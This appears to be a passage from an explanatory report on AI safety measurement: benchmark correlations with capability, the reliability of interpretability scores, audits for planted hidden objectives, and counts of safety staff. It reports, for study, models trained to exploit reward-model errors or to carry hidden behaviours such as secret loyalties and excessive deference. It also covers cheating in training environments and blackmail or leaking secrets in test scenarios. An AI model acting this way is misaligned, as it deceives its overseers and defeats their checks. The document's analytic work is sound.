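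Desai and colleagues confirmed this with answers to individual questions. For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted a simple item response model twice, once with a single ability per AI model and once with a separate ability for each benchmark. They then used AUC, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, to compare how well the two versions predicted held-out answers. Separate abilities raised AUC by only 0.012 on average for pairs of capability benchmarks, but by 0.062 when one benchmark tested refusal and the other over-refusal.

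### The effect of test format

Scores on two benchmarks may also correlate because the benchmarks share a format. Desai and colleagues tested whether a shared concept or a shared scoring format better predicted the correlation between pairs of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks. Shared format had a coefficient of 0.275 and shared concept had one of 0.138. When they grouped formats only by whether an AI judge did the scoring, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and concept had no detectable effect.

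This result needs some caution because the comparison barely separates a benchmark's format from the concept it tests. An AI judge scored all but one of the refusal benchmarks and none of the reasoning or comprehension ones. The exception was a multiple-choice refusal test, and its ranking of models was closer to those of other multiple-choice tests than to those of the other refusal tests, but this is only one benchmark.

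The bias benchmarks offer clearer evidence, since several of them test both gender and race. Desai and colleagues found that the average correlation was 0.72 higher between the gender and race scores of one benchmark than between different benchmarks' scores for the same kind of bias. If the benchmarks measured gender bias and racial bias as such, the opposite should hold. A model's apparent gender bias therefore depends heavily on which benchmark is used.

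Some bias tests also seem to measure something other than bias. BBQ accuracy behaves like a score on a reasoning test, as the gym question suggested. Much of this probably comes from the questions whose passages contain the answer, since scores on them correlate strongly with capabilities. In DecodingTrust-Fair, another bias test, the model guesses from a list of attributes whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and it scores worse if its guesses differ by race or gender. A model that knows more about real income inequality may produce larger differences. Desai and colleagues found that the benchmark correlated negatively with knowledge tests, and that this correlation was stronger than its correlation with other bias tests by 0.14 on average.

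None of this proves that the safety benchmarks are badly made. Desai and colleagues compare the problem to the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborns. It adds up five signs that need not be correlated, and nobody thinks it invalid for that reason. What counts as biased or unsafe may also depend on the user and the setting. This is a fair defence of the individual tests, but it doesn't justify a company publishing one of them as its measure of bias, because if bias has many aspects, one test covers only a few.

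### How a pattern disappeared with more models

All these correlations depend on which models the researchers tested. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) explain with unusual candor how this can go wrong. They studied benchmarks for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with software tools. In R-Judge, a model reads records of agents at work and decides which are unsafe. AgentHarm measures how much of each harmful task a model completes.

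Across 18 models, Wang and colleagues found almost no correlation (+0.02) between safety on AgentHarm and the share of harmless R-Judge records that a model correctly judged harmless. With only seven models, the correlation was −0.64, which looked like a trade-off in which models that resisted harmful tasks were also prone to false alarms. When they repeatedly drew seven of the 18 models at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction, which is roughly what chance would produce if the two rankings were unrelated.

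The R-Judge measure's correlation with MMLU also fell as more models were included, from 0.85 among the first nine to 0.16 among 20. Researchers who looked at only the first nine could have concluded that the measure was just another capability test.

The results from Ren and colleagues are more reliable, but they rest on only 26 chat models. If those models were independent, a correlation of 80% would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 60% to 90%, and a correlation of 30% would have one of about −10% to 60%. The true intervals are probably wider, because models from one developer often share data and training methods. On this evidence, ETHICS and TruthfulQA are clearly correlated with capability. The estimates are much too imprecise to show which side of the 40% cut-off a nearby benchmark falls on, and the table above doesn't establish whether Discrim-Eval is related to capability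 at all.

Wang and colleagues also show that a headline score may reflect neither safety nor capability. R-Judge's main measure is F1, which combines the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct with the share of unsafe records that the model identifies. Because 52.7% of the test records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" is right 52.7% of the time and identifies every unsafe record, so its F1 is 2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527), or 0.69. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

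AgentHarm has a different weakness, which is that it counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. The small model Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm safety score of the 18 models and nearly the lowest score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Its AgentHarm score doesn't show whether it refused the harmful tasks or tried them and failed. If it tried and failed, a more capable version that was just as likely to attempt them would be more dangerous.

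### Can a safety gain from capability still be real?

One objection to this approach is that a property can improve with capability and still be a safety property. People's height and weight are correlated, but bathroom scales still measure weight. Likewise, TruthfulQA's 81.2% correlation with capability does not show that it fails to measure truthfulness.

Ren and colleagues overreach when they write that a high correlation with capabilities means a benchmark likely measures capabilities rather than distinct safety attributes, because the correlation alone can't establish that. They also make a narrower claim that holds up better. If a benchmark measures a real safety property that rises with capability, future models will probably improve on it anyway, and safety researchers would do better to work on problems that larger models won't solve. By this argument, a developer can claim less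 credit for a better score on a benchmark that correlates highly with capabilities, though the improvement may be real.

Total risk may rise even as models score higher on truthfulness and moral knowledge. Ren and colleagues point out that the same growth in capability that raises truthfulness scores also gives models more knowledge of weapons. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) makes a related argument: safety tests assess a model's potential for harm, so one may reasonably judge GPT-5 less safe than GPT-2, because only GPT-5 could help with weapon design.

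Capability and safety scores could also rise together because the developers with the strongest models do the most safety work, even if capability itself contributed nothing to safety. Results for base models, which have not yet had the training that turns them into chatbots, suggest that this is not the full explanation. Developers do much of their safety training at that later stage, yet Ren and colleagues still found correlations with capability of 69.7% for TruthfulQA and 64.2% for MT-Bench among base models.

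For other kinds of safety, the developer seems to matter a good deal. Wang and colleagues tested whether models resist jailbreaks and whether they avoid blackmail and leaking secrets in fictional scenarios. Among models from the same developer, the correlation between capability and safety averaged +0.26 for jailbreaks and −0.14 for the scenarios, and its sign varied between developers. Models with similar scores on knowledge tests differed in safety depending on their developer. Each developer contributed only a few models, so these results are suggestive at best.

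Researchers could learn more from an experiment than from any of these comparisons. They could train one model at several sizes with the same recipe, then apply a safety technique to some copies and not to others. Without such an experiment, the cause of a difference in safety scores remains uncertain, even after adjusting for capability. The experiment would still not solve the problems of rare failures and of models that recognise a test.

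### Which results do developers publish?

Outsiders can't calculate a capabilities correlation from published results because too few developers report the same safety tests. Stanford HAI has noted this gap in three successive annual reports. In the latest, only one of the seven models, GPT-5.2, had a published result on StrongREJECT, a test of resistance to jailbreaks. Desai and colleagues checked 11 releases from April 2025 to March 2026 for the benchmarks in their collection. Eight reported a version of MMLU, three reported BBQ accuracy, and only Grok 4.1 reported tests of sycophancy and hazardous knowledge.

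BBQ accuracy is convenient for companies to report because it behaves like a reasoning test and so tends to improve with each stronger model. There is no evidence that companies choose it for that reason. Habit would explain the choice equally well, since BBQ is well known and easy to run. Whatever the reason, two of the three releases that reported BBQ accuracy included no other bias test for readers to check it against.

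Developers can also choose which test conditions to report. On AILuminate, a safety benchmark, several leading models earned ratings of "Good" or "Very Good" in ordinary use, according to Stanford HAI. Every model tested did worse under jailbreak attempts. A company could accurately report only the first result and omit what a cautious buyer most needs to know.

Stanford HAI finds that independent public platforms such as Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI's benchmarking hub concentrate on reasoning, coding, mathematics and work with images rather than safety. Part of the reason is that some safety properties depend on context, and a fairness measure that suits a hiring tool may not suit a hospital. That reason is weaker for jailbreaks and refusals, where the same test can apply to most chatbots. Computing time is not much of an obstacle to these tests either. Desai and colleagues collected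 their data on 53 models with about 1,050 hours of processing on H200 chips, or less than half a day on a cluster of 100.

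## What does an interpretability score measure?

The tests in the previous section measure what a model writes or does. Interpretability researchers study its internal workings, partly in the hope of finding dangerous tendencies that behavioural tests miss. Most of the scores they publish measure only how well a research tool does a narrow task, so a higher score does not necessarily mean a better understanding of AI systems.

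Many of the scores concern sparse autoencoders (SAEs). When a language model reads a passage, each of its layers turns every token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers called activations. A single number in the list often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers can't simply read off what the model is representing. An SAE is a small network that rewrites the list as a sum of a few "features", each of which ideally corresponds to one concept, such as baseball:

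x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Here *x* is the list of activations, each *d* is a fixed direction belonging to one feature, and each *z* is how active that feature is on the current token. An SAE may have tens of thousands of features, but nearly all the *z* values are zero for any given token.

### Reconstruction and sparsity

Researchers train an SAE to copy the activations closely while using few features. They usually measure sparsity by L0, the average number of features active on a token. One measure of the copy's accuracy is

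explained variance = 1 − (average squared error of the copy) / (average squared distance of the activations from their mean).

A score of 0 means that the copy is no better than guessing the average every time, and 1 means that it is perfect.

For another measure, "loss recovered", researchers put the SAE's copy of the activations back into the model and check how well the model still predicts the next token. Suppose the model's prediction error is 2.0 normally, 2.4 with the copy and 10.0 when researchers replace the activations with zeros. The score is (10.0 − 2.4) / (10.0 − 2.0), or 95%. This score can make the copy seem more complete than it is, because replacing the activations with zeros raises the error so much that any reasonable copy scores well by comparison.

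None of these figures depends on whether the features mean anything to a person. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) gives the extreme case of an SAE with unlimited features, which could reconstruct every activation perfectly with one feature active at a time. It would be a lookup table with a separate entry for each state of the model, and it would explain none of them.

### Automated interpretability

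Nobody can check tens of thousands of features by hand, so researchers have language models do it. They collect passages in which a feature is active, and one model writes a short description, such as "mentions of baking". A second model (or the same one) is given only the description and some new passages, and predicts where the feature will be active. The score measures how well the predictions match the feature's actual activity.

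In a test called detection, the second model decides which passages activate the feature. Suppose it sees ten that do and ten that don't. If it picks nine of the first group and two of the second, it is right about 17 of the 20 passages, or 85%. In fuzzing, it decides whether the words highlighted in a passage are the ones that activate the feature. In simulation, it predicts how active the feature is on every token, and the score is the correlation between its predictions and the real values.

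All three measure how well a short description predicts a feature's activity. A feature that is active only on the word "the" can get an almost perfect score, though it reveals very little about how the model reasons.

The average over many features can also mislead because researchers usually pick features at random, which gives a rarely active feature the same weight as one that is active all the time. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed this out in 2025. Suppose an SAE has 990 clear features, each active on one token in 10,000, and ten obscure ones, each active on half of all tokens. A random sample would suggest that 99% of the features are interpretable. But a typical token activates about five obscure features and usually no clear ones, so the obscure features account for 98% of activations. Smith and colleagues therefore tried weighting each feature's score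 by how often the feature is active.

### The faithfulness of a circuit

A circuit is a set of parts inside a network, and of connections between them, that supposedly does a particular job. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, use the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which the model should complete with "Mary". To test a proposed circuit, they leave it alone and disable the rest of the network by giving every other part the values it would have had on a different sentence. Then they measure how much of the original behaviour survives:

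faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full network) − m(nothing)).

Here *m* is the model's preference for the correct answer over the answer that fits the other sentence, and "nothing" means that every part is disabled.

Suppose the correct answer for the other sentence is "Anna". The full network scores "Mary" 3 points higher than "Anna", and with every part disabled it scores "Anna" 3 points higher, so *m* is −3. If a circuit with 2% of the connections scores "Mary" 1.5 points higher, its faithfulness is (1.5 + 3) / (3 + 3), or 0.75. A second circuit scores "Mary" 4.5 points higher and has a faithfulness of 1.25. It does better than the full network because it leaves out parts that raise the score of the wrong answer.

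Which circuit is better depends on the purpose. Someone looking for the parts that help with the task should prefer the second. Someone who wants to explain the network, including its mistakes, should count both as equally far from the ideal score of 1. MIB has a separate measure for each purpose, and both combine results across many circuit sizes so that the ranking doesn't depend on a single size.

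The second measure, where 0 is best, clearly separates good methods from guesswork. Random circuits in the model Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.74 on the Mary task, while the best methods scored 0.01. On a harder set of school science questions, random circuits again scored 0.74 and the best method scored 0.18.

Still, a method can score well on faithfulness and fail to find a circuit that is known to exist. Mueller and colleagues trained a model to contain a particular circuit, then measured how well each method ranked the true connections above the others, using AUC, where 0.5 is chance. A method that tests connections one at a time scored 0.28, although it had come close to perfect on the Mary task in the older model GPT-2. The researchers gave it fewer examples because it is slow, which may have lowered its score. The best method on this check scored 0.81.

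### Do the scores detect learning?

If a score measures what a model has learned, it should be much lower for a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia, a family of open language models. They replaced the models' learned values with random numbers and trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the results. In many settings, automated interpretability and reconstruction scores were similar for the real and the randomised models. The gap was clearer in the smallest models than in larger ones.

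When Heap and colleagues fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each word, its interpretability scores fell almost to chance. They suggest that text has its own structure, with many words that appear only rarely, and that a random network preserves some of it. An SAE can then find features for individual words, which are easy to describe. Features tended to cover a wider range of words in later layers of trained models, but not of randomised ones. The standard scores don't capture this difference, which is probably the more interesting one.

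Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model intact and handicapped the SAE instead. They fixed some of its parts at random values, or kept its feature directions close to random starting points, and trained the rest. The handicapped SAEs did nearly as well as ordinary ones:

| Score | Ordinary SAEs | Handicapped SAEs |
|---|---|---|
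| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The handicap sometimes left a good deal of room for learning. In one version, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated), so up to 36% of its squared length could lie in new directions. The results show that these scores are weak evidence of good features, not that ordinary SAEs learn nothing.

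Artificial data allows a more direct test because researchers know its true features. Korznikov and colleagues built activations out of 3,200 features, some common and some rare. Four SAE designs reached an explained variance of 0.71, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%. The recovered features were mostly common ones. If real models are similar, a good reconstruction score is especially weak evidence that an SAE has captured rare concepts, which may include the ones that matter most for safety.

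Some newer scores pass this kind of check. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compares trained SAEs with an untrained one on two collections of labelled images. An existing score, CKNNA, was higher for the untrained SAE, but TAPAScore was almost zero for it. The problem may therefore be fixable where people have labelled the concepts in advance, though nobody has a list of all the concepts inside a language model.

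### How much depends on the set-up?

A feature's interpretability score can change a great deal even when the feature stays the same. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) varied the text collection, the random sample of passages, the model that writes the descriptions and the wording of those descriptions. Together, these choices accounted for more of the variation in scores than the SAE's design did. For simulation scores on a small Pythia model, the random sample alone accounted for 59% of the variation and the SAE's design for less than 7%.

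With a fresh sample of passages, the ten highest-scoring features overlapped with the previous ten about as much as expected by chance on every measure except fuzzing. With fuzzing, just rewording a description changed which features scored well. Heap and colleagues relied mainly on fuzzing, but their result probably holds because they compared averages over 100 features, which vary much less than scores for single features.

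*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports that five repeats of an automated interpretability test on one SAE had a standard deviation of only 0.004 around an average of 0.839. But a repeatable average isn't enough to choose between similar designs. Chanin trained four variants of one design three times each and calculated 34 scores for each one. Only seven of the scores distinguished the variants with any confidence. Four of those seven measured reconstruction, and none was automated interpretability. For several of the other scores, the best variant changed with each round of training.

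Two scores failed more seriously. Both involve removing the features most closely tied to a concept and checking what else changes. When Chanin removed 500 features at a time, both scores fell as training went on, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one.

### Do better scores bring more useful tools?

Karvonen and colleagues ran SAEBench, a set of eight tests, on more than 200 sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Gains on the usual proxy scores did not reliably bring better practical performance. The Matryoshka design, which nests small sets of features inside larger ones, was slightly worse on the usual scores but best on five of the eight tests. One of those five checks for a fault called absorption. For example, a feature for words starting with S is active on 95% of such words but inexplicably misses the rest.

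Chanin, who co-wrote SAEBench, later found two of the five scores unreliable, as described above. The case for Matryoshka SAEs now rests on the other three, so it is weaker than it first appeared but still reasonable.

A harder test for any tool is whether it beats a simple alternative. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested how well various methods could detect each of 500 concepts in a passage. SAEs had an average AUC of 0.695. The difference between the model's average activations on texts with and without the concept gave a direction that scored 0.942. Even a program that only counted words scored 0.914.

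The descriptions of the SAEs' features caused much of their low score. When Wu and colleagues instead used labelled examples to pick the best feature for each concept, the score rose to 0.917. This didn't improve steering, which means changing a model's activations so that its answers include the concept. On a scale from 0 to 2, SAEs scored 0.165 for steering with the original features and 0.157 with the newly chosen ones. Telling the model in the prompt to include the concept scored 0.894.

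Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, offer a partial rebuttal. They labelled features by matching them to tags on online forum posts, such as "baseball", and tuned the steering strength for each feature separately. SAEs then performed close to LoRA, a form of further training that takes little compute, but still worse than prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best matches and screened out features that seemed poor at steering, so their result shows what the best features can do and doesn't establish that SAEs can steer by any chosen concept.

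Smith and colleagues studied a task closer to safety, detecting harmful user requests. They trained detectors on some types of jailbreak and tested them on others. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, was nearly perfect even on the new types. A single SAE feature couldn't fit the training examples. A combination of about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the new types. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap. A probe trained on the SAE's copy of the activations also did worse than one trained on the originals, which suggests that the copy had lost relevant information.

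After these results and similar ones elsewhere, the Google DeepMind team made basic SAE research a lower priority. In other comparisons, Mueller and colleagues found SAE features no better than the model's unprocessed activations for locating a concept, and Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) matched several apparent successes of SAEs with simpler methods in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. A related post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, concludes that reconstruction error may be a poor proxy for the tasks people care about.

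These results about SAEs don't show that interpretability as a whole is failing. Linear probes also look inside the model, and Smith and colleagues think they could monitor leading systems today with little compute. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to SAEs, because a probe needs examples of what it is meant to detect. SAEs are attractive mainly because they might reveal something nobody had thought to look for, and a test of detecting harmful requests doesn't measure that.

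### Why the scores don't add up to progress

Suppose the average interpretability score in published papers rose from 0.80 to 0.90 over two years. Calling this progress in understanding AI would require knowing that the papers studied comparable models and layers, used similar text and had the same model as judge. Otherwise, differences in any of these could explain the rise. A change of judge is a particular problem when comparing safety with capability, because a more capable language model may write better descriptions and make better predictions from them. Progress in capability could then raise the score with no change in the SAE.

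Epoch AI can compare models tested on different benchmarks because other models have been tested on both. An SAE is trained on one layer of one model, and its features have no obvious counterparts in another model, so interpretability scores have no similar overlap that would put them on a common scale.

Unlike an exam mark of 80 out of 100, an interpretability score also has no agreed total, because nobody knows how many features a language model has. Smith and colleagues doubt whether a single true set of concepts exists. An automated interpretability score is an average over the features that an SAE found, so the features it missed don't lower the score.

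The same score can therefore mean less on a larger model. Imagine a small model with 10,000 concepts and a large one with 100,000. An SAE finds 5,000 concepts in the small model, and another finds 10,000 in the large one. If the descriptions are equally good, both SAEs might score 0.85. Researchers would have found twice as many concepts in the larger model, but coverage would have fallen from 50% to 10%. The 90,000 missing concepts might be trivial, or they might include whatever makes the larger model dangerous.

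Scores can also be lower on larger models. In the AxBench detection test, SAEs averaged about 0.75 on Google's Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and about 0.65 on the 9-billion-parameter version. The simple subtraction method scored about 0.94 on both. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and each had its own SAEs. Both models, like all those in MIB, are far smaller than the leading commercial systems.

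### The case for proxy scores

Researchers mostly use these scores to find out which of two methods works better, and a score can help with that even if it doesn't measure safety. If two teams run their methods on the same model with the same data and judge, most objections to comparing scores across models no longer apply. Despite his criticisms, Chanin argues that reliable proxies let small improvements build on one another and add up to real progress. When proxies are unreliable, researchers put effort into changes that only look like improvements.

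MIB is the best example so far. It has fixed tasks and a private test set, and its scores clearly separate good methods from random ones. Mueller and colleagues say the results made them more confident that the field has made real progress. Researchers then competed on MIB. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods worked particularly well for finding circuits, and that more flexible ways of extracting concepts substantially improved results.

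Poor metrics can also be improved. The most reliable test in Chanin's audit was a revision of an older one, using 113 datasets instead of five. Karvonen and colleagues treat reconstruction and sparsity as necessary but not sufficient, which seems right. An SAE that reconstructs activations badly is unlikely to be much use, so a reconstruction score helps rule out poor tools, but it can't show how much of a model people understand.

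### Finding a planted flaw

A more direct test is to hide a flaw in a model and see whether investigators can find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, the automatic graders that developers use in training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three found the hidden objective, using SAEs, attacks on the model's behaviour and searches of its training data. The fourth team, which could only chat with the model, did not find it.

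Unlike the other scores, this test has a known answer and a result that matters for safety. It doesn't show how much interpretability helped, because the successful teams also had the training data. Searching that data by meaning, without an SAE, was also a good way to find clues. The SAEs' contribution is less impressive if a search engine could have found many of the same clues.

One model with one flaw is also a very small sample. Sheshadri and colleagues (2026) built a larger test, *AuditBench*, from 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as excessive deference to users or secret political loyalties. An AI agent investigated the models with different sets of tools. Interpretability tools sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only worked through prompts and replies. Some tools that did well when tested alone failed to improve the agent's results, so a tool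 that scores well at finding relevant evidence may not help in an actual investigation.

Planted flaws may leave clearer traces than flaws that arise by accident, because researchers choose them and train them in deliberately. The investigators also usually know that there is a flaw to find, and will keep looking until they find it. A real auditor needs to know how often a method raises a false alarm, so a complete test should include models without flaws.

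### Amodei's goal for 2027

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that the company aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. He cited Anthropic's experiment with planted flaws as early practical experience. This 2027 goal is better than a target for reconstruction error or the number of features because it concerns what people can do with the tools.

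None of the tests above shows that Anthropic or anyone else has reached the goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most real flaws in models. The closest evidence comes from the auditing exercises, where investigators can find some planted flaws, but interpretability is often not the most effective way to find them. Other methods may succeed where SAEs fail, and "by 2027" could mean either the start or the end of that year. But finding some planted flaws is still far short of the goal, and on this evidence it looks unlikely to be met on time.

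A claim to detect 80% of the problems in a commercial model would also be hard to verify. An investigator who found 45 of the 56 flaws in AuditBench would have a detection rate of 80%, but to calculate that rate for a commercial model, Anthropic would need to know how many problems the model has, including the ones nobody has found.

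## How many people work on AI safety, and why do the counts differ?

Published estimates of how many people work on AI safety range from a few hundred to a few thousand, mostly because they cover different groups. Headcount measures an input to safety research and is much easier for outsiders to picture than interpretability scores, which measure an output.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) gives the most detailed count. It lists the safety organisations McAleese could find and estimates the staff of each in full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two people working half time count as one. He had done the same in 2022. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026), a Bloomberg column, instead uses a search for individual employees by Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours gives broader estimates in a 2023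 post, *How many people are working directly on reducing existential risk from AI?*, and later in *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* (Qureshi, 2026) repeats the later figure.

| Source | Date | Who counts | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese, earlier count | 2022 | Staff of listed safety organisations | 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTEs |
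| *How many people are working directly on reducing existential risk from AI?* | 2023 | People working directly on existential risk from AI | 400 (90% interval: 200 to 1,000), plus about 800 in complementary roles |
| McAleese | September 2025 | Staff of a longer list of organisations | 604 technical and 500 non-technical FTEs |
| Qureshi | February 2026 | People focused on the most important risks from advanced AI | "A few thousand" |
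| Olson, from Glass.ai | March 2026 | Safety staff at four AI companies | 373 |

"Technical" work here is research on AI systems themselves, and "non-technical" work is mostly policy, governance and advocacy.

The estimate of a few thousand is the least well supported. 80,000 Hours considers McAleese's total of 1,100 a likely undercount because it includes only organisations that explicitly describe their work as AI safety. This is a good reason to expect a higher number, and a few thousand could be right, but the guide gives no calculation for it, so nobody outside the organisation can check it.

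### Counting by organisation

McAleese's technical list covers 70 organisations with 629 FTEs, including 25 at three organisations that had closed. For each organisation, he looked at the team page, LinkedIn and published research, then made what he calls an intuitive guess. A third of the entries are exactly 5 or 10.

The guesses are rough, but errors in opposite directions cancel. If every guess were off by about 30% at random, the total would typically be off by only about 5%. Missing organisations are a bigger problem because they always lower the total. A university group that studies robustness alongside other topics may not appear on a list of safety organisations. Coverage of non-English-speaking countries also looks thin. Only one technical entry, Yaodong Yang's group at Peking University, is recognisably Chinese, and its 10 FTEs are less than 2% of the total.

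Some errors, such as double counting, push the count up. A reader commenting on the 2022 count, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, pointed out that one person listed at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence was already listed under another Cambridge centre. The Leverhulme Centre had 21 senior and junior fellows, many of whom also worked elsewhere, and a reply gave a conservative estimate of five. The 2025 list gives the centre 25 FTEs. The centre may have grown, but a looser rule about who counts could also explain the increase.

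The growth rate is less reliable than the total. McAleese fitted a curve to his data and found that technical staff had grown by 21% a year. But he assumed that every organisation had always had its current number of staff, so his data show 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year it was founded. The curve therefore leaves out growth within organisations and mostly reflects how often people founded new ones.

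The simplest alternative is to compare the two totals, which rose from 300 to 604 in three years, or 26% a year. But part of that growth comes from better searching, because some organisations on the longer list already existed in 2022 and were missing from the first count. One reader noticed that McAleese's estimates for past years kept going up. In 2022 he had put the number of technical researchers in 2016 below 50, and the 2025 data put it above 100. The reader calculated that if McAleese was still overlooking people at the same rate, the true number in 2025 was 50–100% higher than his count, or between 900 and 1,200. McAleese replied that the new assumption about past staff explained some of the revision, so this correction is probably too large.

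McAleese's 21% growth figure can't establish whether safety is keeping up with capabilities, because the method behind it ignores growth inside existing organisations. Another reader compared the figure with a chart of capability researchers, whose numbers seemed to be growing by 30–40% a year, and concluded that safety was growing more slowly. That may be true, but the gap could come entirely from the growth the method leaves out.

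### Counting by person

According to the version of the column in Mint, Glass.ai instead searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources for staff doing safety work at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Its definition of safety work included aligning AI tools with human values, keeping them secure and preventing them from driving users into psychosis.

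The result for Anthropic was 119 people, about three times the 40 technical FTEs on McAleese's list six months earlier. The company was growing fast, but different definitions probably explain more of the gap. McAleese says he included teams working full time on technical safety or interpretability, which leaves out most of the people who protect users or secure the company's systems. He also concedes that many other employees may work on safety some of the time, and that his figures for the large companies may be too low. He listed 30 technical FTEs at Google DeepMind, and a reader thought the true figure was already above 40.

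Job titles make the search harder. AI companies give many of their researchers and engineers the title "member of technical staff", which doesn't show whether they make models safer or more capable. Glass.ai included people with such titles if they might work on safety. It also included fellows on temporary contracts and bug bounty participants, who are paid for reporting flaws and are often not employees. The count could therefore be too high in places, although Olson thinks it misses some relevant staff.

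OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic told her the estimates were too low. Anthropic said it embeds safety across all its key teams and that considerably more than 119 employees work mainly on making advanced AI less risky. OpenAI described its safety teams as large and growing, and Google DeepMind said an extensive team contributed across the company. xAI didn't respond. None of the companies supplied its own figure, before the search or after seeing the result.

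The companies' objection that the estimate is too low is plausible, but only they could test it. A company that knows the estimate is too low must have some idea of the right number, or at least of which teams the search missed. It could publish its own count and its definition of safety work, so that readers could judge whether the definition was too broad. Until a company does this, 373 is a rough estimate of the number of people whose safety work is visible from outside.

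### A share of what?

The four companies together had more than 11,000 employees, so the 373 were at most 3.4% of the total. Olson calls the investment in safety roles close to a rounding error. The percentage is less informative than it looks, because the 11,000 include all staff, such as salespeople and lawyers.

Sales teams in particular have been expanding. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) found that sales-related jobs made up 31% of Anthropic's openings in March 2026, up from 17% a year earlier. At OpenAI the share rose from 18% to 28%. If a company with 100 safety staff among 2,000 employees hires 1,000 salespeople, the safety share falls from 5% to 3.3%, although the company still has 100 safety staff.

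The number of people working on capability is a better denominator for comparing safety with capability. If a fifth of the 11,000 employees did research, for example, 373 safety staff would equal 17% of the researchers, though some of the 373 work on security or user protection and aren't researchers. But nobody outside the companies knows the real number of capability researchers, who are hard to identify from job titles, as safety staff are. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* gathers data on staff at the main developers, which helps with estimating total headcount but not how many of them work on capability.

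### Do 150 reassigned engineers count?

Five months after the column, Anthropic published a figure that shows how much the count depends on the definition. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Anthropic began a push to harden its defences in early April and temporarily moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. The company also moved some researchers from training models to safeguards and security. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

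Glass.ai found 119 safety staff at Anthropic in March. Adding the 150 engineers would more than double that count, to 269.

Some of the Anthropic engineers who worked on security and reliability could reasonably be counted as working on AI safety. Glass.ai's definition covers security, and several firms on McAleese's list specialise in it. Anthropic's engineers cut the number of accounts with access to model weights (the learned values that make up a model), blocked outgoing traffic from computing clusters by default, and improved the isolation of the environments in which models run. Almost anyone would consider it a safety problem if an intruder stole a model or a model broke out of its test environment. Reliability work is harder to include, because keeping a service online doesn't make it less dangerous. Anthropic did not say how many people worked on security and how many on reliability.

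The work was also temporary. If each engineer spent three months on it, the 150 would add about 38 FTEs over a full year, for a total of about 157. All three totals, 119, 157 and 269, would be defensible counts of the people who worked on safety at Anthropic in 2026. A newspaper that used the lowest total for one year and the highest for the next would report a large increase in safety staff even if the company had hired nobody.

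The same post offers some support for Anthropic's claim that safety work is spread across its teams. The company says that faulty training environments, such as tasks a model can pass only by cheating, contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour. In April it froze changes to these environments for about a month while the staff who had built them tested and repaired them, and it flagged more than 10% for problems. These staff build tasks that make models more capable, but during that month they may have done as much for safety as anyone with "safety" in their job title. A search of LinkedIn would have missed them. Counting them as safety staff all year would overstate their safety work, though, since some of them had built the faulty environments.

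### Job postings

Job postings are a tempting proxy for headcount when companies won't publish staff numbers. Epoch AI archives Anthropic's and OpenAI's postings daily.

Job postings indicate whom a company wants to hire, but give little information about how many people it already employs. Denain and Hutcheson explain that a team with 20 openings may be large and growing or may not exist yet, and that a single listing may lead to one hire, ten or none. A company may also advertise a safety job to replace someone who has left.

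Shares of job postings can mislead in the same way as shares of staff. In March, research made up 12% of Anthropic's openings and 7% of OpenAI's, but the two companies may have had about the same number of research openings. OpenAI's 21 openings in chip development were 3% of its total, so it had roughly 700 openings, about 50 of them in research. Anthropic had a little over 400 openings by July, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI and Anthropic are pulling in different directions*. If it had about as many in March, about 50 of those were also in research. Neither company's research figure separates safety from capability.

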